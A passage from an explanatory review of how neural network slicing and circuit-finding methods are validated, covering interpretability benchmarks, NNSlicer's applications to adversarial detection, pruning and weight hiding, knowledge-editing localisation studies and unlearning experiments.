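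It uses the faithfulness score at circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarises the curve in two ways. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, then

circuit performance ratio (CPR) = the area under f(k)

circuit–model distance (CMD) = the area between f(k) and 1.

A method whose circuits all had a faithfulness of 1.4 would have a CPR of 1.4 and a CMD of 0.4. Someone looking for the parts that help a model do a task would want a high CPR, while someone explaining everything the model does would want a low CMD.

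Both areas use a linear scale for size, so circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections account for half of the total, and circuits below 1% account for a hundredth. The summary scores are therefore of very little use to someone who wants a small slice.

*MIB* also includes one planted circuit, for the task with names, built with a technique like InterpBench's. Researchers can therefore directly compare how well a method finds that circuit with how well it scores under ablation.

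| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD on the same task in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
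| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Patching each connection separately has the best CMD but the worst AUROC, below even the random ranking. Information flow routes compares what one component writes with what another reads, without any interventions. It ties with a leading method on the planted circuit but has a CMD fourteen times as high. Attribution patching with mean ablation does well on the planted circuit but badly on CMD, probably in part because the CMD test uses altered prompts.

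The columns come from different networks, so some of the disagreement may be due to the networks rather than the scores. There is also only one planted circuit, and the random ranking's 0.44 suggests differences of a few hundredths mean little. The separate patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which could explain some of its failure. Even so, the order in one column does not predict the order in the other.

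For the four trained models, the best method on average was attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs. The newest published ranking appears to be in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and got the best CPR on GPT-2 small's name task, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs, but it submitted results only for the two smallest models. Another team kept connections whose scores had the same sign across resampled data. It got very low CMD scores on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it did worse than plain attribution patching, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

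Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, and that the best choice seems to depend on the metric. *Circuit Fingerprints* (February 2026) still used integrated gradients over inputs as a baseline and called it one of the leading gradient-based methods. The benchmark's leaderboard remains open to new entries.

### Are planted circuits too tidy?

Circuits that emerge in ordinary training are less clearly separated from the rest of the network than planted ones. In InterpBench's network for choosing names, replacing a typical component of the circuit changed nearly every answer, and replacing one outside it changed almost none. Gupta and colleagues ran the same experiment on GPT-2 small, using the circuit that researchers had found by hand. Replacing a component inside the circuit changed 2.8% of answers on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some components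 outside mattered more than some inside. Each planted network also does only one job, while a language model does thousands with the same neurons. A method that works well on planted circuits could therefore fail on learned ones.

Gupta and colleagues reply that their networks are a minimum standard, since a method that can't find the circuit in them won't find one in a large model. They also show that their networks are less artificial than compiled ones. For one program, their network's weight distribution was a distance of 0.16 from that of a normally trained network, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network.

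The reply only partly works. Plain attribution patching came last on InterpBench but had a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small's name task, close to the best. If it failed on InterpBench because the planted networks have unusually small gradients, that cause may not exist in a trained model. So a poor result on planted circuits doesn't rule a method out unless trained networks share the cause of the failure. Chang and colleagues offer more reassuring results, since they planted sentences in real language models and got nearly the same ranking of methods from text that the models had learned by themselves.

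Another option is to use circuits that researchers found by hand as the answer key. *IBCircuit* (2026) does this for two tasks in GPT-2 small. Its method beat earlier ones on the names task but did worse than ACDC on the year-completion task. However, Shi and colleagues found that the handmade year circuit is not minimal, so a method may lose points for leaving out connections that do nothing. Handmade circuits also leave it unclear whether some parts belong. For example, GPT-2 small's first feed-forward block affects 99.9% of answers in the names task, but the researchers who found that circuit didn't study the block.

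Planted networks are still the better test, provided that a ranking holds up across more than one way of planting.

### A fair test of slicing

None of these comparisons includes NNSlicer, critical decision paths or any other method presented as slicing. The closest methods select neurons by activation or integrated gradients. No existing benchmark would fit NNSlicer well, because the benchmarks all use transformers and NNSlicer has no rule for attention. InterpBench's known circuits are made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so it has no right answer for single neurons. *MIB* accepts neurons, but for a feed-forward block it counts the outputs as neurons, not the activations inside the block that gave Arora and colleagues their small circuits.

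The missing experiment would keep four things the same for every method:

- **The network.** Train about 20 small convolutional classifiers with InterpBench's method, assigning each step of a known computation to chosen neurons and penalising any effect from the rest. Plant backup neurons in some of them, to see how each method handles redundancy. Applying this training to single neurons is untested, so the experimenter must first check that ablating random groups of unplanted neurons leaves the output alone.
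- **The unit.** Score single neurons, with each convolutional filter counting as one. Score connections separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that a test which keeps every connection leaving a chosen component can make a circuit look better than it is, because the component can use connections that the method never selected.
- **The slice size.** Take the same number of neurons from every method, and repeat at several sizes. NNSlicer's scores are whole numbers, so many neurons will tie at the cutoff. Breaking the ties at random many times and averaging the recall would prevent the order of the neurons in memory from affecting the result.
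- **The ablation.** Recall needs no ablation, which is its main advantage. The keeping and removal tests should also run on every slice, with zero, mean and resample ablation, so that the experimenter can see which ones agree with recall.

The comparison should include NNSlicer, critical decision paths, activation × gradient, integrated gradients, patching one neuron at a time, and a learned mask. It should also include the most active neurons and random slices with matching layer sizes. Methods that need a reference, such as NNSlicer's averages, should all compute it from the same images. Settings such as NNSlicer's threshold θ should be chosen using a few networks that are excluded from the final scores.

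If a 50-neuron slice from NNSlicer contained 18 of 20 planted neurons and the 50 most active neurons contained only 6, that would be the first direct evidence that slicing locates the responsible neurons better than the simple rule of picking the most active ones.

The comparison would take a modest amount of computing time. Gupta and colleagues usually trained each network in one to eight hours on one graphics card. At NNSlicer's speed on ResNet10, slicing 100 images on each of 20 networks would take about 22 hours one image at a time, or two hours in batches.

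## Whether success in an application validates a slice

Until someone runs that comparison, the main evidence for slicing is what people have done with slices. The argument from such uses has three steps:

1. An engineer uses a slice for a task, such as shrinking a model.
2. The task goes better than it does with other selections of neurons.
3. So the slice contains the neurons that matter for the output.

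The third step follows only if the task would have gone badly with the wrong neurons. Zhang and colleagues tried NNSlicer on three tasks that differ greatly in this respect.

### Detecting manipulated images

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. To detect such images, Zhang and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict an image's label from its slice instead of its pixels. The tree's input is the list of contribution scores for the synapses, and it was trained on the slices of 10,000 normal images. For a new image, NNSlicer computes the slice for the label the network gives it, and the detector flags the image if the tree predicts a different label from the network's.

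They tested this on ResNet10 and the CIFAR-10 images with 17 attacks. For each attack, they altered 500 images, kept the ones that fooled the network, and mixed them with the unaltered originals. They also gave the same kind of tree the raw activations of the convolutional layers and, separately, the "effective path" from a method by Qiu and colleagues, which collects the neurons and synapses with a positive effect on the prediction. This method resembles Xie and colleagues' critical decision paths, and Zhang and colleagues criticise it for leaving out evidence against the label and for including neurons that have large values on every image.

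In the table, precision is the share of flagged images that were adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial images the detector flagged, both averaged over the attacks. The last column follows from these two numbers because each test set had equal numbers of normal and adversarial images. The last row was calculated rather than measured in an experiment.

| Input to the decision tree | Precision | Recall | Normal images wrongly flagged |
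|---|---|---|---|
| NNSlicer's scores | 0.83 | 1.00 | about 20% |
| Effective paths | 0.67 | 1.00 | about 49% |
| Raw activations | 0.63 | 0.62 | about 36% |
| None (guess one of ten labels) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 90% |

The perfect recall is only a little better than guessing would achieve, since a tree that guessed would disagree with the network nine times out of ten and so catch 90% of the adversarial images. Precision is the better measure, and NNSlicer clearly does best on it. Its lowest precision was 0.65, on the attack that changes a single pixel. The effective path's precision there was 0.50, which means it flagged every image. If changing one pixel can change how the network classifies an image, the image was probably borderline to begin with, so its slice may be hard to classify even before the attack.

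A precision of 0.83 also depends on half the images being adversarial. If only one in a hundred were, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for each correct one. The effective path may also have been at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues note that detectors like Qiu's are usually trained on both adversarial and normal images, but in this comparison every tree was trained only on normal ones.

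None of this tests whether the neurons in a slice are responsible for the label. The detector never keeps or removes a neuron. It needs only slices that differ between classes and don't fit the label when an attacker has altered the image. Suppose a neuron responds to roads but has no effect on any output. Adding it to every slice would help the detector, because an image labelled "truck" with no road in it is suspicious. The result does show that NNSlicer's scores hold more usable information about the label than raw activations do, but neurons that have no effect on the label could hold such information too.

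### Pruning for a few classes

A classifier needed only for dogs can do without the parts that recognise trucks. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed contribution scores for a chosen group of classes, using images of those classes. In each layer, they ranked the synapses by the size of their scores and removed the lowest-ranked share, along with any neuron that lost all its synapses. They repeated this for 210 groups drawn from CIFAR-10's ten classes.

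With 55% of the weights removed and no retraining, the network still classified about 80% of the chosen classes' images correctly on average. Two well-chosen controls kept their accuracy only while less than about 45% of the weights were removed. One removed the synapses with the smallest weights, and the other used NNSlicer's scores for all ten classes instead of the chosen ones. Removing whole neurons by their average weight did badly, as did pruning with effective paths.

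This is a keeping test with zero ablation, applied to connections, so it bears directly on sufficiency. The control with all ten classes is especially useful because it differs from the main method only in the slicing criterion. An uneven distribution of cuts may explain part of semantic slicing's result on AlexNet, but it can't explain NNSlicer's success, because NNSlicer cuts the same share from every layer. The slices are also specific to their classes, since accuracy fell much further on the other classes than on the chosen ones. Pruning by weight produced little difference between the two groups.

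However, the kept 45% is a large slice, and 80% accuracy falls short of full accuracy. The experiment also doesn't show that the network needs those synapses, because a different 45% might have done as well. It doesn't show that the sliced network reaches its answers in the original way either. Reducing the four-neuron network from earlier to {a, q} would count as successful pruning, even though the original output came through b and p.

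When Zhang and colleagues removed still more weights, they retrained the pruned networks for one pass over 10,000 images. NNSlicer's networks again did noticeably better than the others. This result is useful for making small models, but it is weaker evidence about the original network because the pruned networks had been retrained.

### Hiding weights from a thief

The third task is to protect a model that runs on other people's devices. Running a whole network under encryption is slow, so the owner might encrypt only the most important weights. Zhang and colleagues hid the half of the parameters with the highest scores for a group of protected classes. To simulate a thief who has the other half and some labelled images, they then retrained the network for five passes over those images.

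Hiding the half of the weights chosen by slicing kept a thief's accuracy on the protected classes below 10%, even after retraining with 50,000 images. Accuracy was above 30% when the hidden half was chosen at random, by weight or by effective path. With the effective path it was 90%, so hiding those weights gave no protection.

This is a removal test followed by retraining. It supports something close to necessity, since the behaviour is lost and the thief can't train it back. Few of the tests described earlier are as demanding.

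This accuracy is suspiciously low, though. A thief with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images could discard the stolen weights and train a new network, which would almost certainly get more than 10% right after five passes. The exposed half must therefore have made learning harder than starting from scratch. Perhaps retraining changed only the hidden weights, or perhaps the exposed weights, which favour the unprotected classes, kept biasing the answers towards those classes, on which the network did stay accurate. Either way, the result depends on how this thief retrained. A control in which the thief trains a new network from scratch would show how much protection the slice provides.

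### Passing on fewer defects

A later application uses slices during transfer learning, in which a developer trains a large pretrained model (the teacher) further for a new task to produce a student. The student can inherit the teacher's defects. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) explains that further training leaves most of the teacher's weights in place, so adversarial images that fool a public teacher will probably fool its students too.

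*ReMoS* (2022), short for relevant model slicing, aims to reduce the defects a student model inherits from its teacher. It runs the student's data through the teacher, records which neurons the data activate, and uses this record to pick the weights relevant to the new task. The student inherits only those weights and learns the rest from scratch. In experiments with seven kinds of defect, four models and eight datasets, this cut inherited defects by 63% to 86% on vision tasks and by 40% to 61% on language tasks. Accuracy fell by about 3% on average.

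The small loss of accuracy suggests that the slice holds enough of the teacher's knowledge to train a good student. This is a weak form of sufficiency, because the student's own training could make up for a poor slice.

The fall in defects is harder to interpret. The defects may have been in the weights outside the slice. But an adversarial image depends on the exact weights of the network it was made for, so restarting *any* large share of them should make the attack less reliable. Restarting the same number of randomly chosen weights in each layer would separate the two explanations. If this reduced defects just as much but lowered accuracy far more, the slice would have found the useful weights but not the faulty ones.

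### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

Language models allow a more direct test of whether success in an application shows that a method found the right location. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit a fact. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Rome. The edits work very well, which seems to confirm that tracing found where the model stores its facts.

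Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit to a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. They traced each one and then edited it at each of nine layers. If P is the probability of the new, false answer, their measure of success is

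rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before) / (1 − P before).

An edit that raises P from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

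Those last two figures probably exaggerate the point. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance must be between the last layer and the others, and tracing had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, such as ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and four other goals:

- making the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject,
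- erasing the fact,
- strengthening the fact,
- making the model give the right answer in spite of the noise.

Across all of these editing goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variance remained unexplained. It helped most with the last goal, which copies the set-up of causal tracing, but even there an engineer would do better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

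One reading is that the localisation is wrong. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives some support for this, since it traced the same fact to different layers when the wording changed. It traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third sentence. These are only a few examples, and a model may really recall a fact at different depths for different sentences. But a method that edits one layer needs a single location, and tracing gave a different one for each of these sentences.

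Hase and colleagues prefer the other reading, that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing is used to find which states carry the fact while the model runs, whereas editing is used to find where a change would best alter the answer. Suppose that layer 16 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit to layer 6 that adds 8 to the logit of "Rome" will change the answer, even though layer 6 played no part in the original one. On this view, a fact could be stored in many layers, and the model happens to store it in some of them.

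Recent results favour the second reading. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, activation × gradient and zero ablation of feed-forward layers all located facts in the same layers, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between tracing and the other two. The match between tracing and the best layers to edit was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in later layers that none of the three methods identified. Because the three methods agreed, a faulty tracing method can't easily explain the mismatch in Dream.

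The 0.98 doesn't contradict the earlier result, because it comes from comparing layers after averaging over many facts. Tracing may well find the part of a model where facts are usually recalled but not identify which layer suits a particular fact.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work found the same weak link in more models. The paper chooses layers by gradients instead. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) is a partial exception. It compared layers chosen by causal tracing with the last three layers of Gemma 3. On fine-grained tests, edits at the traced layers carried over better to related questions (75.01 against 70.90) but were worse at leaving other answers alone (17.43 against 19.83). However, the last three layers are a weak baseline, and a better one would be a fixed early-to-middle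 layer, as in ROME.

### When random places work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, built a case where steps 1 and 2 hold and step 3 fails. They started from a published method for making a model more truthful. It trains a simple classifier on each attention head's output to tell true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and adds a fixed vector to those heads' outputs to make the model's answers more truthful. They applied it to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and tested it on questions that people often get wrong.

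The 16 chosen heads gave far better results than random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the standards of most work on slices, this would be enough to validate the choice of heads.

But the same activations determine both the choice of heads and the push. A head with a poor classifier also gets a badly estimated push, so the comparison may favour the chosen heads whether or not they are special. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using a form of fine-tuning that can act only through those heads. The best edit at the chosen heads worked about as well as unrestricted fine-tuning, but so did the best edit at random heads in many cases. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective as unrestricted fine-tuning, although none of the five had an accurate classifier.

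The chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rate fixed answers, so they may have some connection with truthfulness. The experiment covers only one model and one behaviour, but it is still a clear counterexample. It suggests that any slice used as a place to intervene should be compared with random controls that have their own tuned intervention.

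This problem affects NNSlicer's pruning less because pruning only removes parts of the network. An edit adds new information, and in a large network, information added in many different places can reach the output. Retraining also adds information, so the results for hiding weights and for transfer learning are harder to interpret than the result for pruning without retraining.

### Usefulness as the standard

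An engineer can reply that none of this matters, because a slice only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic reply, and Zhang and colleagues present their applications as demonstrations that NNSlicer is useful. Program slicing became established in much the same way, by helping programmers.

For pruning, this seems right, because accuracy on new images is all the validation the pruned model needs.

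The same standard can count against a method, because a useful step has to do better than one that takes less computation. An editor who skips causal tracing and always picks the same good layer does just as well. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that this result, from Hase and colleagues, makes the extra computation hard to justify on its own terms. NNSlicer's slow backward phase likewise has to do better than rules as simple as removing the smallest weights, and in the pruning experiment it did.

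Success in one task is also weak evidence of success in another. In NNSlicer's comparisons, effective paths worked passably for detecting adversarial images but poorly for pruning, and hiding them did not protect the model. If detection had been the only test, they would have seemed a reasonable way to find important neurons.

Success is harder to interpret when the test of usefulness is easier than the real use, as in unlearning, which means making a model forget something. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They let training on each group of people change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the details were. This is a finer version of the planting that Chang and colleagues did with whole neurons, and it mixes the planted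 facts with ordinary training text.

They then used three existing methods to remove the email addresses of some of the people, and measured how accurately each method targeted the right weights by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. SimNPO, the best of the three at removing the addresses, did almost as well as a method that was given their location, but its AUROC was only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the informed method. So a method can do the task very well while changing weights almost everywhere.

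The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues attacked the models by training them a little further on other people's details and then asking for the forgotten addresses again, up to 200 times. The informed method leaked the fewest addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and the other two leaked a large share of those they were supposed to have removed. An engineer who cared only about usefulness would have wanted to know this, and a test of location would have given an early warning.

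The warning isn't always reliable. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the informed method did, and one of the weaker methods leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. Two of the three methods look for relevant parts of the model before changing anything, but one of them chose its layers based on earlier research instead of tracing these models. The low scores therefore show that current unlearning misses the right weights, but they don't show that a careful search for those weights would fail.
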